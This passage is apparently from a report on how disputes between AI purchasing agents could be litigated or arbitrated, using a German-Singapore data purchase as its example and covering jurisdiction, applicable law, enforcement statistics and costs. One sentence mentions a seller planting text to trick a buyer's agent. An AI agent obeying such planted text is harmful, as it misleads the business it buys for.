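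A German court may treat the other side's account of an item as proven if a party obstructs an inspection that it could reasonably have allowed. The IBA Rules let a tribunal infer that a document is unfavourable to a party that neither produces it when ordered to nor gives a satisfactory explanation. This inference doesn't require proof of bad intent. It is a better rule for agents than one that requires such proof, because their owners can switch off logging before anything goes wrong and then truthfully say that they destroyed nothing.

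For the $90,000 deal, it would be fair to hold a business's failure to produce a log against it, even without other evidence. A business that lets software commit it to that much money should expect to have to show what the software did. The $40 batch is too small to justify an argument about why a log is missing, so a platform could set the consequence in advance. Each side would have two days to upload its agent's messages, and a side that uploaded nothing could not dispute the other's copy.

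## Which national court could hear the case?

A cross-border claim raises three questions: whether a court may hear the case (jurisdiction), which country's law applies, and whether courts elsewhere will enforce the judgment. Each question has its own rules. A court in Munich could accept the German manufacturer's claim, decide it under Singapore law, and issue a judgment that no court in Singapore would enforce. A claimant should therefore first find out where the other side keeps its money and whether courts there would enforce the judgment.

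### Why a server's location is a poor guide

The purchase doesn't become Irish or American even if the manufacturer's agent runs on rented servers in Ireland and sends its prompts to a model in Virginia. Cloud companies move work to wherever they have spare capacity, so the location could change between two messages without the buyer or seller noticing. If server location decided jurisdiction, a company could also choose a country's courts by renting a server there.

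Under the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications (United Nations, 2007), a place of business is somewhere a company keeps a lasting establishment for its trade. If the company names a place of business, courts presume that it is correct unless the other party shows that the company has none there. Under article 6, a place does not qualify merely because the company's equipment is there or because others can reach its system from there. A web address ending in .de or .sg does not create a presumption that the company's place of business is in Germany or Singapore, although a judge may weigh it with other evidence.

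The convention does not apply to "virtual companies" with no lasting establishment, because its drafters could not agree on a test for them. A seller that consists of an agent and a cryptocurrency wallet could easily fall into this category.

UNCITRAL lists 21 parties to the convention, and Germany is not one of them. The convention also doesn't assign cases to courts. But European rules locate companies in much the same way, by their registered office, central administration or main place of business. In May, UNCITRAL (2026) suggested including the place-of-business rule in a planned single text on electronic commerce. In the example, the buyer is German and the seller is Singaporean, regardless of where their models ran.

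### If the contract names no court

German courts take their jurisdiction rules from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012*, usually known as Brussels I. Its basic rule is that a claimant sues in the defendant's home country. If the manufacturer had not paid, the supplier could sue it in Germany.

The manufacturer's own claim is harder to bring in Germany because the supplier is outside the EU, so article 6 leaves jurisdiction to German national law. One German rule gives jurisdiction to the courts at the place of performance, which for files sent from Singapore is probably Singapore. Another lets a claimant sue a foreign company that has assets in Germany, such as money that other German customers owe it, but the Federal Court of Justice also requires a sufficient connection between the dispute and Germany.

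If a German court did take the case, it would determine the applicable law under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I. Where the parties have not chosen a law, article 4 generally selects the law of the country where the seller or service provider is based. Singapore law would therefore apply, and the German judge would probably need an expert to explain it.

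The UN's sales convention, which both countries have joined, could replace much of Singapore's ordinary sales law if the files count as goods. The law is unsettled on whether downloaded data are goods, and UNCITRAL is working separately on contracts for providing data.

Whether an AI agent is a tool or a legal agent also affects which country's law applies. If it is a tool, Singapore law decides whether the manufacturer consented. Article 10 of Rome I lets the manufacturer rely on German law to show that it did not consent, but only if it would be unreasonable to judge its conduct by Singapore law. If the AI is a legal agent, Rome I does not cover whether it could bind the manufacturer. A separate German rule does, and it often depends on where the agent habitually resides. Software has no habitual residence, which is another reason to prefer the tool theory.

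If the manufacturer sued in Germany, it would probably be unable to enforce the judgment in Singapore. Mondaq, a legal publisher, lists ten places whose judgments Singapore enforces under its reciprocal enforcement statute, including Australia, India and the United Kingdom but not Germany. The manufacturer would therefore have to start a new lawsuit in Singapore for the judgment debt. The Singapore court would ask whether the supplier had been present in Germany or had submitted to the German court's jurisdiction. If the supplier had stayed in Singapore and ignored the case, the Singapore court would not enforce the judgment.

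A Singapore judgment also faces obstacles in Germany. Without a treaty, German courts enforce foreign judgments only if reciprocity exists, according to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025). They also apply German law to decide whether the foreign court had jurisdiction, and refuse enforcement if the defendant did not get proper notice, according to Mondaq's *Comparative Guides*.

The manufacturer should therefore sue in Singapore. Its courts have jurisdiction over the supplier, which is based there. The supplier's bank account is probably there too, so the manufacturer probably wouldn't need to enforce the judgment abroad.

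### If the contract names a court

The parties can avoid most of these problems by choosing a court in their contract. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) has produced two treaties on the subject, but only one covers this pair of countries.

| | 2005 Choice of Court Convention | 2019 Judgments Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (through the EU) | In force since October 2015 | In force since September 2023 |
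| Singapore | In force since October 2016 | Has neither joined nor signed |
| Clause needed | One that gives a court exclusive jurisdiction | None in many cases |
| Consumer contracts | Excluded | Included |
| Can help in the German case | Yes, with an exclusive clause | No |

The dates for the older treaty come from HCCH's list *Convention of 30 June 2005 on Choice of Court Agreements*, which included 39 parties in November 2025. HCCH's list for the newer treaty has entries up to late December 2025. The newer treaty takes effect for a new member about a year after it joins, so even if Singapore had joined in January 2026, it would not yet apply there.

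LegaCarta's *Convention of 30 June 2005 on the Choice of Court Agreements* sums up the older treaty in three rules: the chosen court has jurisdiction, other courts must decline the case, and courts in other member countries must enforce the judgment. Singapore put the treaty into law through the Choice of Court Agreements Act 2016, as The Legal 500's *Enforcement of Judgments in Civil and Commercial Matters* (2025) explains.

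If the terms give the courts of Munich exclusive jurisdiction, the supplier can no longer defeat the judgment by ignoring the case, because it accepted that court when it agreed to the clause. It could still resist enforcement on narrow grounds such as fraud or lack of notice. If the clause names Singapore instead, a German court would have to decline the case, and the manufacturer would have to sue in Singapore.

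Two agents can probably make such a clause without a person reading it. The treaty accepts writing or any other form that the parties can consult later, which would include a saved chat. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under the Brussels rules in *El Majdoub* (2015), where a car dealer had clicked to accept a website's terms without necessarily opening them. The court held that the chance to save and print them before the sale was enough. A purchasing agent that downloads the terms before it pays should easily meet that standard.

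The clause has to be worded correctly, though, because one under which the parties "may" sue in Munich is not exclusive, and neither is one that restricts only the buyer. HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025) notes that the newer treaty covers both kinds. That would help against an English supplier, because the United Kingdom has applied the treaty since July 2025, but it doesn't help against a company in Singapore.

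The manufacturer also can't escape the clause just by arguing that the contract is invalid, because the law treats a choice of court as a separate agreement. It would need to show that its agent had no authority to accept the clause itself. If the clause names Singapore and the Singapore court finds it valid, a German court can't reopen that point at the enforcement stage. A company that let its agent accept terms for a $40 purchase might therefore have to argue in Singapore about whether it agreed to litigate there. Companies should list acceptable courts in the agent's mandate, next to the spending limit.

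### If the buyer is a consumer

Suppose the buyer is instead a retired machinist in Stuttgart whose agent buys the $40 batch for a hobby. If the supplier directs its business to Germany, article 18 of Brussels I lets him sue in his home court, even though the seller is outside the EU. Terms requiring him to sue in Singapore don't take this right away, because consumers can give it up only after a dispute arises.

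His home law protects him too. Under article 6 of Rome I, the supplier can choose Singapore law in its terms but can't use that choice to remove protections that German law makes mandatory. These include the right to a remedy when digital content does not match the contract. A "sales are final" clause would therefore not defeat his complaint about wrong labels, though it might defeat the manufacturer's.

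AI agents make it harder to tell whether a seller directs its business to a country. Under the recitals to Rome I, an accessible website is not enough. A German buyer's agent may find sellers that never sought German customers, and a seller's agent may reply in German only because its model can. A court might look at whether the seller quoted German sales tax or told its agent which countries to serve. It would be fair to treat a seller whose agent accepts buyers from everywhere as directing its business everywhere, since the seller could exclude Germany with one line in the agent's instructions.

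The machinist could win at home and still collect nothing. Article 2 of HCCH's *Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements* (2005) excludes consumers, and the 2019 treaty doesn't apply in Singapore. His right to sue at home therefore helps him mainly against sellers with assets in Europe.

### What the three claims would cost

German court fees rise with the size of the claim, while Singapore has a cheap tribunal for small claims. The figures below are approximate and exclude translation and travel costs.

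| Claim | In a German court | In Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| $13 | Court fee of €120 | Small-claims fee of S$50 (about $40) for a business |
| $300 | Court fee of €120 | Small-claims fee of S$50 for a business |
| $30,000 | Court fee of €1,400, plus lawyers' fees of €3,000 for each side | Ordinary lawsuit, normally with a local lawyer |

The party that wins in a German court can recover the court fee and its lawyer's statutory fee from the loser, but only if the loser has assets to collect. German civil cases take very roughly half a year on average in the local courts and a year in the regional courts, which would hear the $30,000 claim. Serving papers on a company in Singapore can add months, and an expert may have to inspect the labels.

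Germany also has a summary procedure for money claims, but it is no use here because German law generally doesn't allow it when the papers would have to go to a country such as Singapore. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2026* (2026) describes how it works. The court issues a payment order without examining the evidence, and the case becomes an ordinary lawsuit if the debtor objects and either side wants to continue.

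Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals hear claims of up to S$20,000 over goods and services, or S$30,000 if both sides agree. Lawyers can't appear for the parties, so the German company would have to send an employee or ask to take part by video. The tribunal could hear the $300 claim if it accepts that a set of image files is a good or a service, but half a day of an engineer's time to prepare costs about as much as the claim. The $30,000 claim is worth nearly S$40,000, which is over both limits.

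In every EU country except Denmark, a buyer can use the European Small Claims Procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. The claimant fills in a standard form, the defendant has 30 days to reply, and the court normally decides from the written documents. Neither side needs a lawyer, and the judgment is enforceable in the other participating countries without a further court procedure.

If the supplier were French, this procedure would suit the $300 claim well, although Brussels I might still require the manufacturer to file in France. The manufacturer could not use it against the Singapore supplier in a German court, because at least one party must live or be based in a participating country other than the court's own. Early use was also modest. The European Commission reported in 2013 that applications in the previous year ranged from three in Bulgaria to 1,047 in Spain. Claims were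 then limited to €2,000, so later use may be higher.

The $13 claim isn't worth bringing in any court. The $300 claim is worth bringing only if someone at the company cares about the principle. For the $30,000 claim, a careful company would first try hard to settle, then sue if its evidence was good.

### Do AI agents need courts at all?

Some writers on the crypto economy would leave courts out entirely. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that agents can't be sued or made to testify, and face no real consequence beyond termination for breaking a contract. He proposes escrow run by smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. In his example, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the program checks the proof and releases the payment.

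But a claimant can sue the company that sent the agent. Xu's example also avoids the difficult kind of dispute, because it involves a computation, which can come with a proof that it is correct. No such proof is possible for a photograph of a gear tooth. A program that checked only the files' hash would have paid the supplier the full $90,000 even though a third of the collection's labels were wrong.

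Xu's argument is stronger for agents with no human sponsor, which he hopes will hold their own money, because a court would have no obvious defendant. But courts have acted against people they couldn't name. In a 2022 case over a digital collectible, Singapore's High Court froze the asset even though the claimant knew the defendant only as "chefpierre". The court let the claimant serve the papers through Twitter, Discord and the defendant's cryptocurrency wallet. Xu's argument is strongest for disputes over payments of a few cents, which no court will hear.

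Courts also produce precedents, which private forums can't do well. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979) that private judges have little reason to produce them, because the parties pay for the decision while everyone else gets the benefit of the rule. *Moffatt* was a small claim, yet lawyers in other countries still discuss it because a public tribunal published its reasons. If every dispute between agents ended in a confidential ruling, companies would keep paying to argue the same points about authority and mistake.

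Precedents have limits too. They come slowly; the final judgment in *Quoine* came nearly three years after the trades. A Singapore ruling also doesn't bind a German judge. Large companies can settle cases they expect to lose, so published decisions may favour them.

One reason to keep courts available is their power over people who never agreed to arbitrate. An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, so she can't normally compel the agent provider to hand over its logs or a bank to freeze an account, but a court with jurisdiction over them can. Courts can also stop a powerful company from designing a private forum that nobody can afford to use. In *Uber v Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a clause that would have made a food-delivery driver pay about $14,500 to begin arbitration in the Netherlands. A marketplace could set similar terms for every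 agent that trades on it, and an agent that accepts the first offer it sees is unlikely to object.

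## Does arbitration work for these disputes, and are awards enforced abroad?

An arbitration award is easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment. If the Singapore supplier ignored a lawsuit in Munich, a Singapore court would probably refuse to enforce the German judgment. It would normally enforce an award made in Munich, because Germany and Singapore both belong to the New York Convention of 1958. *In Brief*, an overview on a website about the convention, puts its membership at more than 160 countries, about four times as many as the Hague treaty on choice of court.

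The Convention requires national courts to enforce awards from other member countries, and to send a dispute to arbitration if the parties agreed to arbitrate it and one of them asks. Both duties depend on that agreement. If neither the agents' messages nor the supplier's terms mention arbitration, the manufacturer can arbitrate only if the supplier consents after the dispute has begun, and a supplier that already has the money has little reason to consent.

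### From clause to payment

Suppose the supplier's terms send disputes to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that administers arbitrations, and name Paris as the seat. French law would then govern the arbitration and French courts could set the award aside, but nobody would have to travel to Paris. For the $90,000 deal, ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026) would lead to roughly these steps:

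1. The manufacturer emails a request that sets out its claim and includes the arbitration agreement, and pays a $5,000 filing fee.
2. ICC forwards the request to the supplier, which has 30 days to answer. If the supplier stays silent, the case continues without it.
3. The two companies agree on an arbitrator, or ICC appoints one.
4. The arbitrator consults both sides and sets a timetable. She can decide the case on documents alone, which here would be the messages, the terms and an expert's report on the labels.
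5. She makes her award, normally within six months of the first meeting.
6. If the supplier doesn't pay, the manufacturer takes the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in Singapore and asks it to enforce the award.

The Singapore court does not rehear the case. Even if the judge thinks the arbitrator misjudged the photographs, the court must enforce the award unless one of a short list of objections applies. The manufacturer can then seek payment from the supplier's bank account like any other creditor with a court order.

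### Can an AI agent agree to arbitrate?

Article II of the Convention requires an "agreement in writing", which includes a clause that the parties signed or one contained in "an exchange of letters or telegrams". Chat messages between two agents fit neither description, but this is now a small obstacle. In 2006 UNCITRAL recommended that courts treat these forms as examples rather than a complete list. Article VII also lets a party rely on a country's own law where that law is less strict. German law accepts any telecommunication that leaves a record, and Singapore law accepts an agreement recorded in any form, even if the parties made it orally.

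A saved chat or a downloaded set of terms should therefore be enough. The greater danger is losing it, because anyone who wants to enforce an award must give the court the arbitration agreement or a certified copy. A company that deletes its agent's messages after 30 days could win an award and then struggle to use it. (A seller that uses the Legal Context Protocol can publish a hash of its clause, which helps to prove the wording.)

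Whether the agent had authority to agree to arbitration is a harder question than whether the clause meets the requirements of form. The clause would bind the manufacturer under the tool theory, and probably under the agency theory too, since arbitration clauses are normal in international sales. But some countries are stricter, such as the United Arab Emirates, which requires a company's representative to have specific authority to agree to arbitration. A general power to buy would not be enough there. The mandate can remove this doubt by listing acceptable arbitral institutions and seats alongside the acceptable courts.

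The manufacturer also has to be careful how it argues that its agent had no authority to accept the no-refund term, because it needs the arbitration clause that came with that term. An arbitration clause, like a choice of court, counts as a separate agreement, so it can survive if the no-refund term fails. But if the manufacturer argued that its agent had no authority to deal with this supplier at all, it would lose the arbitration clause too.

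*How Powerful is One Click of a Mouse?* (Murphy, 2026) describes a Californian case about an arbitration clause that a human accepted. An officer of a campaign group bought goods from Walmart's website on the group's behalf. Each time, he clicked a button to agree to Walmart's terms. The group later sued Walmart over missing chemical warnings. The appeal court accepted that his clicks may have committed the group to arbitrate, but held that they could not commit the state of California, for which the group was suing. Similarly, the German agent's acceptance could commit the manufacturer but not the agent provider.

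Other American cases depend on how a website looks. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) reports that a federal appeal court held a man to an arbitration clause after a lower court had objected to the small font and muted text. In July 2026, according to the National Law Review, a federal judge in California refused to make a customer of the beauty chain LaserAway arbitrate. The notice of the terms was conspicuous enough, but the site did not make clear that clicking the button meant agreeing to them.

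Font size and colour matter little to an AI agent, which can read the text regardless. The point about LaserAway's button is much more relevant. A seller whose server returns only a price and a payment address has not told the buyer's agent that paying means accepting anything else. If the seller wants arbitration, it should state in that same message that paying accepts the terms, including the arbitration clause.

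In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) suggests that a buyer whose agent completed the checkout has a better argument that the terms are unconscionable than a buyer who clicked, because the buyer who used an agent had no realistic chance to review them. This argument is persuasive for consumers but weak for a business that chose to have software accept terms unread. A company that buys $90,000 of training data this way should expect the argument to fail.

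### When the buyer is a consumer

The retired machinist in Stuttgart is much better protected. German law holds a consumer to an arbitration agreement only if he personally signed a separate document containing it, or used a qualified electronic signature, so his agent's acceptance in a chat does not bind him to arbitrate.

EU law treats some compulsory arbitration clauses in consumer contracts as unfair. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must annul an award based on an unfair clause, even if the consumer took part in the arbitration without objecting to the clause. American courts usually hold consumers to arbitration clauses, so a Californian seller could win an arbitration against a German consumer and then be unable to enforce the award in Germany.

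The Convention may not cover his purchase in every country. China, India and the United States are among the members that have made reservations limiting it to relationships their own law considers commercial, according to George Bermann, a Columbia University law professor who compared the Convention's use in 44 jurisdictions. The parties could therefore dispute whether a hobbyist's purchase counts as commercial.

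### The grounds for refusing an award

Under the Convention, a court may refuse to enforce a foreign award only on the grounds listed in Article V. The losing party has to prove most of them, but a court can refuse on its own initiative if enforcement would violate its country's public policy or if that country's law bars arbitration of the subject.

| Article V ground | How it could arise in the German purchase | Risk when agents made the deal |
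|---|---|---|
| Incapacity or an invalid arbitration agreement | The supplier argues that its agent could not accept the clause | Higher than usual |
| No proper notice, or no chance to present a case | The notice reached an inbox that only software reads | Higher than usual |
| A decision outside the arbitrator's powers | The award covers earlier orders made on different terms | Higher than usual |
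| An arbitrator or procedure the parties did not agree to | The clause calls for three arbitrators and the institution appoints one | About the same |
| An award that is not yet binding, or that a court has set aside | A French court annuls the award | About the same |
| A subject that local law does not allow people to arbitrate | Local law reserves the dispute for its courts | About the same |
| Public policy | The two agents had fixed prices | Higher than usual |

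A party can challenge the arbitration agreement at the enforcement stage even if the arbitrators have already rejected the same challenge. In *Dallah v Pakistan* (2010), the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce a Paris award of about $20 million because it found, contrary to the arbitrators, that Pakistan's government had never been a party to the arbitration agreement. A few months later, a Paris court, also applying French law, agreed with the arbitrators. Courts in two countries could easily disagree in the same way about whether an AI agent committed its principal to arbitrate.

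An agent that improvises an arbitration clause in a chat could also produce what lawyers call a "pathological" clause, one too defective to work properly, for instance because it names an institution that doesn't exist. *Empirical Analysis of National Court Judgements in Commercial Arbitration* (Sasson, 2022) reports that losing parties objected to defective clauses in 21% of enforcement cases in a large legal database, and that 23% of those objections succeeded. An agent should instead copy an institution's model clause word for word.

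Notice may cause more trouble in practice. Under the ICC's rules, a notice can be emailed to a party's last-known address, and it counts from the day the party received it or would have received it. If only an AI agent monitors that inbox, the agent might treat the notice as a customer complaint and reply accordingly. A company that runs its inbox this way should bear the consequences, but a court might hesitate to hold it responsible if the selling agent had used the address for only one sale.

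Short deadlines make this problem worse. Under the fastest procedure of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC), the parties have three days to jointly choose an arbitrator, according to the text of the rules reproduced by Clyde & Co. A careful claimant would also send the notice by courier to the company's registered office.

The arbitrator can decide only disputes that the arbitration clause covers. An agent that buys every week may accept slightly different terms each time, so an award for a year of purchases could include some that the clause doesn't cover. A court can still enforce the part of the award that the clause covers if it can separate that part from the rest. The arbitrator also can't order the inspection company to pay for its false report on the labels unless that company agreed to the same arbitration.

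Losing parties often object that enforcing an award would violate public policy. Sasson found this objection in 44% of enforcement cases, but it succeeded in only 19% of those. An arbitrator's mistake about an agent's authority would not normally be grounds for it. Price-fixing might be, at least in the EU, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Eco Swiss* (1999) that its competition rules are a matter of public policy. A buyer might also succeed by showing that the seller planted text to trick the buyer's agent and hid this from the arbitrator.

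### How often courts enforce awards

Arbitration lawyers often say that courts enforce about 90% of international awards. *In Brief* gives almost the same figure, based on more than 2,400 decisions in a yearbook, but those decisions are a poor sample because editors chose them for their legal interest.

Wolters Kluwer's *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?* describes a better test of the claim. American researchers searched the dockets of the US federal courts, which list every case filed, and found 960 petitions from 2011 to 2019 to confirm, enforce or annul an international award. The losing party contested the outcome in only 390 of them. After the researchers excluded settlements, withdrawals and a few partial confirmations, 727 petitions remained.

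| Petitions in which the court ruled against the award | All seats | US seat | Seat abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested petitions, substantive grounds only | 5.7% | 3.3% | 10.8% |
| Contested petitions, with procedural grounds | 14.6% | 7.3% | 26.9% |
| All petitions, substantive grounds only | 3.3% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| All petitions, with procedural grounds | 8.0% | 4.1% | 14.3% |

The substantive grounds are objections to the award itself, such as those in article V. A procedural ground might be that the court has no jurisdiction over the losing party.

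If the German manufacturer's supplier were American and the seat were Paris, the last column would apply. The researchers caution against blaming bias for its failure rate of about a quarter in contested cases. A company that accepts an American seat also accepts the jurisdiction of American courts over challenges to the award, but a winner with a Paris award may have to establish jurisdiction separately. Winners with foreign awards may also have brought weaker petitions. The researchers suggest that parties who expect to enforce an award in the United States include consent to jurisdiction there in the arbitration clause. A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction leaves the award intact, so the winner can try to enforce it in another country where the loser has assets.

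Earlier studies found worse results mainly because they used legal databases. Only 42.4% of the 960 petitions led to an opinion on Westlaw, the main American database, and 9.6% to one on Kluwer's arbitration database. When a judge grants an unopposed petition in a few lines, no lawyer will cite the ruling, so databases tend to leave it out and contain mostly contested cases.

This probably explains much of Sasson's less favorable result. Her figures come from the Kluwer database and cover 553 enforcement actions and 504 attempts to annul an award, in 74 jurisdictions, from January 2010 to June 2020. Courts enforced 73% of the awards and annulled 23% of those that losing parties challenged. Sasson acknowledges the selection problem. Her 73% is likely too low for awards in general, but may be a reasonable guide to the first disputes between AI agents, because those disputes will raise new legal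 questions that give losing parties grounds to argue.

Chinese courts fully enforced 91% of foreign awards and partly enforced another 2%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards in China Between 2012-2022*. These rates come from 193 of the 203 rulings found in two databases, so the study shares the weakness of the older research. The rate of enforcement may be high partly because a lower court needs a higher court's approval to refuse a foreign award. Where the dates were known, 46% of applications took no more than 180 days, but 8% took longer than 720.

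Russia provides the best evidence on small awards. Wolters Kluwer's *Statistical Analysis of the Application of the New York Convention in Russia* covers 472 applications from 2008 to 2017, about half of them for less than €50,000. Courts granted 378 (80%), rejected 45 and did not consider the other 49, mostly for procedural reasons. They enforced only 58% of the total value, so larger awards were enforced less often than smaller ones. That is encouraging for a $30,000 claim, although more than three-fifths of the claimants came from Ukraine or Belarus, and all the rulings predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

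### A court order is not yet money

All of these studies count rulings, so they don't show whether the manufacturer would actually be paid. Many losing parties pay without going through a court. The usual estimate is also 90%, though it seems to come largely from people's impressions. Corporations in a 2008 survey described by Mondaq (2008) reported needing enforcement proceedings in only 11% of cases.

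The law professors Trey Childress, Jack Coe, Catherine Rogers and Christopher Drahozal used awards and court files to calculate that losers voluntarily complied with at most 74.2% of ICC awards with an American seat, according to Pepperdine Caruso School of Law's *Complying in the Shadow of the Award*. The figure is an upper limit because, when there is no court case, the files look much the same whether the winner was paid in full or gave up.

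It is also hard to separate voluntary from forced payment, since losers often pay after the winner has gone to court but before the court compels them. The four professors suggest that parties write interest on late payment and collection costs into the arbitration clause. Two agents could add both terms at almost no cost.

Very little is known about how much money winners collect. Commercial awards are mostly confidential, and a court file may end with a judgment against a company that has no assets. Even for awards against governments, which are far more public, Strain, Lie and colleagues (2024) found few systematic studies of whether the governments had paid.

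### Why agents' small deals may do worse

The evidence comes mostly from disputes large enough to justify lawyers on both sides. In the Chinese study, 58% of claims of known size were for at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000). People had usually negotiated those contracts, and the parties often expected to do business in the same industry again. A seller that exists as an agent and a cryptocurrency wallet has much less reason to protect its reputation.

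Court enforcement rates also exclude most small awards, because taking an award to a foreign court costs thousands of dollars and hardly anyone does it for $900. Even if a court would grant 95% of such petitions, a seller that knows the winner is unlikely to file one can ignore a small award.

Cheap, high-volume arbitration has a worse record than the Convention's statistics suggest. In 2018 China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts not to enforce awards that some arbitration commissions had issued for online loans before any dispute arose. In the United States, the National Arbitration Forum handled huge numbers of small consumer-debt claims until 2009, when it agreed to stop after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hidden ties to the debt-collection industry. A marketplace that sent thousands of agent disputes to one arbitration company would be a valuable customer, so buyers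 would have good reason to ask who chose the arbitrator.

Arbitration institutions are preparing for disputes involving AI agents. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) lists "agentic commerce" among the cases it accepts (AAA, *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*), and in July it announced a panel of arbitrators for such cases (AAA, 2026). Neither page mentions a decided case.

### What an arbitration would cost

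The AAA's international division (ICDR) charges $1,450 to file any claim below $75,000 and $2,375 to file one for $90,000, according to its *International Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026). If the arbitrator schedules a hearing on the evidence, the claimant owes another $1,150 or $1,825, respectively. These fees don't cover the arbitrator's pay.

The table gives the approximate cost of arbitrating a claim for a full refund of each purchase, and of arbitrating the $30,000 claim over the bad labels alone. The ICDR figures are for a case with no hearing and an arbitrator who charges $500 an hour, for three hours on the two small claims and 15 hours on the others. The ICC figures come from its expedited fee scale. The SIAC figures are half the fee caps in SIAC (2025), as Rajah & Tann Asia describes for the centre's Streamlined Procedure, plus the filing fee and the minimum administration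 fee.

| Claim | ICDR | ICC | SIAC | Chance of success needed at ICDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $2,950 | $7,400 | $6,300 | 99% |
| $900 | $2,950 | $7,400 | $6,300 | 77% |
| $30,000 | $8,950 | $7,400 to $9,300 | $6,300 | 23% |
| $90,000 | $9,875 | $8,800 to $17,100 | $8,600 | 10% |

The last column assumes that the arbitrator orders the loser to repay the winner's costs. If the claim is A and the costs are C, a claimant who wins and collects is better off by A, and one who doesn't is worse off by C. Arbitration is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of winning and collecting is greater than

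C ÷ (A + C).

For the $900 claim, that is 2,950 ÷ 3,850, or 77%. Few claimants can be that confident about a seller they have never met. The manufacturer would also have to risk $2,950 to recover $900, which its finance department would be unlikely to approve.

Arbitration looks much better for the larger claims, but these prices exclude lawyers and experts. If they cost another $10,000, the manufacturer would need a 39% chance of success to break even on the $30,000 claim and 18% on the $90,000 one. It would also have to advance most of the money, and perhaps the supplier's share if the supplier refuses to pay. A lawsuit in Germany would be cheaper for the $30,000 claim, but an arbitral award would be easier to enforce in Singapore than a German judgment. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the AAA also offers a documents-only procedure in which an AI system drafts the award, for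 a flat $2,500 that includes a human arbitrator.

Consumers pay less. If the supplier's terms name the AAA's consumer rules, the *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026) caps the machinist's filing fee at $225. The supplier would owe $375 for filing, $1,400 for case management and $300 for each hour of the arbitrator's time, or $2,675 in total if the arbitrator needs three hours. Refunding $40 would be cheaper for the supplier. But the machinist normally cannot recover his $225 even if he wins, so he would need a reason other than money to file.

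### Faster procedures

Most of these institutions now have a shorter procedure for smaller cases. ICC's expedited rules apply automatically to disputes of up to $4 million if the parties agreed to arbitrate on or after 1 June 2026 and have not opted out. Normally one arbitrator decides the case, and can limit the documents and skip the hearing. According to Pinsent Masons, 63% of the expedited awards made up to 2024 came on or around the six-month deadline, and ICC moved only 17 cases out of the expedited procedure.

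SIAC's Streamlined Procedure has a target of three months from the arbitrator's appointment to the award, and it applies by default to disputes of up to S$1 million (about $780,000). ICC's new "highly expedited" procedure also has a three-month target, but it applies only if both sides expressly agree to it. Two agents could do that in a single exchange of messages.

Under the highly expedited rules, the parties can also agree that the arbitrator need not give reasons for the award. Morrison Foerster's *2026 ICC Arbitration Rules Expand Procedural Flexibility for Commercial Disputes* warns that some countries may treat missing reasons as grounds for challenging an award. Agents should refuse this option, because a page of reasons takes little work to write and the loser's home court may expect them.

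Fast procedures can also conflict with the arbitration clause. In *Noble Resources v Shanghai Good Credit* (2017), a Shanghai court refused to enforce a SIAC award because the contract required three arbitrators and SIAC had appointed one under its expedited rules. An agent that picks a fast procedure should make sure the clause provides for a single arbitrator.

Even the fastest of these procedures is too slow to stop a supplier from emptying its account. The ICC can normally appoint an emergency arbitrator within two days, but this costs $50,000, more than half the price of the largest version of the German purchase. Bermann found that many countries do not treat provisional orders as awards they must enforce. It would usually be better to apply to a court where the supplier has its bank account.

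### Putting many small claims together

One faulty selling agent could sell the same bad photographs to hundreds of buyers, who would then have similar claims. The AAA has a special fee scale for 100 or more similar claims with coordinated lawyers. For disputes between businesses, AAA's *Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule for Non-Consumer and Non-Employment/Workplace Disputes* (2026) sets an initial charge of $20,000, which counts towards later fees of $925 for each of the first 500 cases. A case worth less than $150,000 costs another $800 if it reaches a decision.

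If 100 companies each wanted $900 back, their claims would total $90,000, but the AAA's fees would be $172,500, not including the arbitrators' pay. Even with 2,000 claimants, when the charge for additional cases falls to $625, the average fee would be $1,575 per claim. That is still more than the $900 each company wants back, so the discount is useful only for larger claims.

Arbitration works much better if one buyer combines its own claims. If the manufacturer's agent had bought a $900 set from the same supplier every week for two years, the manufacturer could ask for about $90,000 in a single arbitration. ICC's rules allow one case to cover several contracts if the arbitration agreements are compatible and the parties may have agreed to decide the claims together. The manufacturer's agent should insist on the same arbitration clause in every purchase. With regular suppliers, it should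 also avoid the highly expedited procedure, because those rules do not allow anyone to merge cases or add another party.

SIAC introduced "coordinated proceedings" in 2025, according to CMS's *Singapore International Arbitration Centre releases SIAC Rules 2025*. An arbitrator who has several cases with a common question can hear them together or decide one first while the others wait. An expert could then inspect the photographs once, although every buyer would still have its own case and pay its own fees.

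Letting a few test cases decide the rest would be cheaper, but a court may find that unfair to people who had no part in them. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), an American appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration clause, partly because the arbitration company's rules for mass claims let decisions in a few test cases govern the others, whose claimants had no right to be heard in the test cases. A marketplace that wanted to settle agents' disputes in batches would have to let each buyer opt out of the test result or at least comment on it, and either would add to the cost of a $40 claim.

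## What did eBay's online dispute system achieve, and why?

Arbitration is too expensive for the $40 and $900 versions of the German purchase. But the online marketplace eBay handled tens of millions of disputes a year, averaging about $100 each, and software closed most of them without a lawyer or a filing fee. This worked mainly because eBay controlled the traders' accounts and, after it bought the payment company PayPal in 2002, much of their money. Two agents that meet on the open internet have no such company between them, so they can copy only part of eBay's design.

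### How eBay built it

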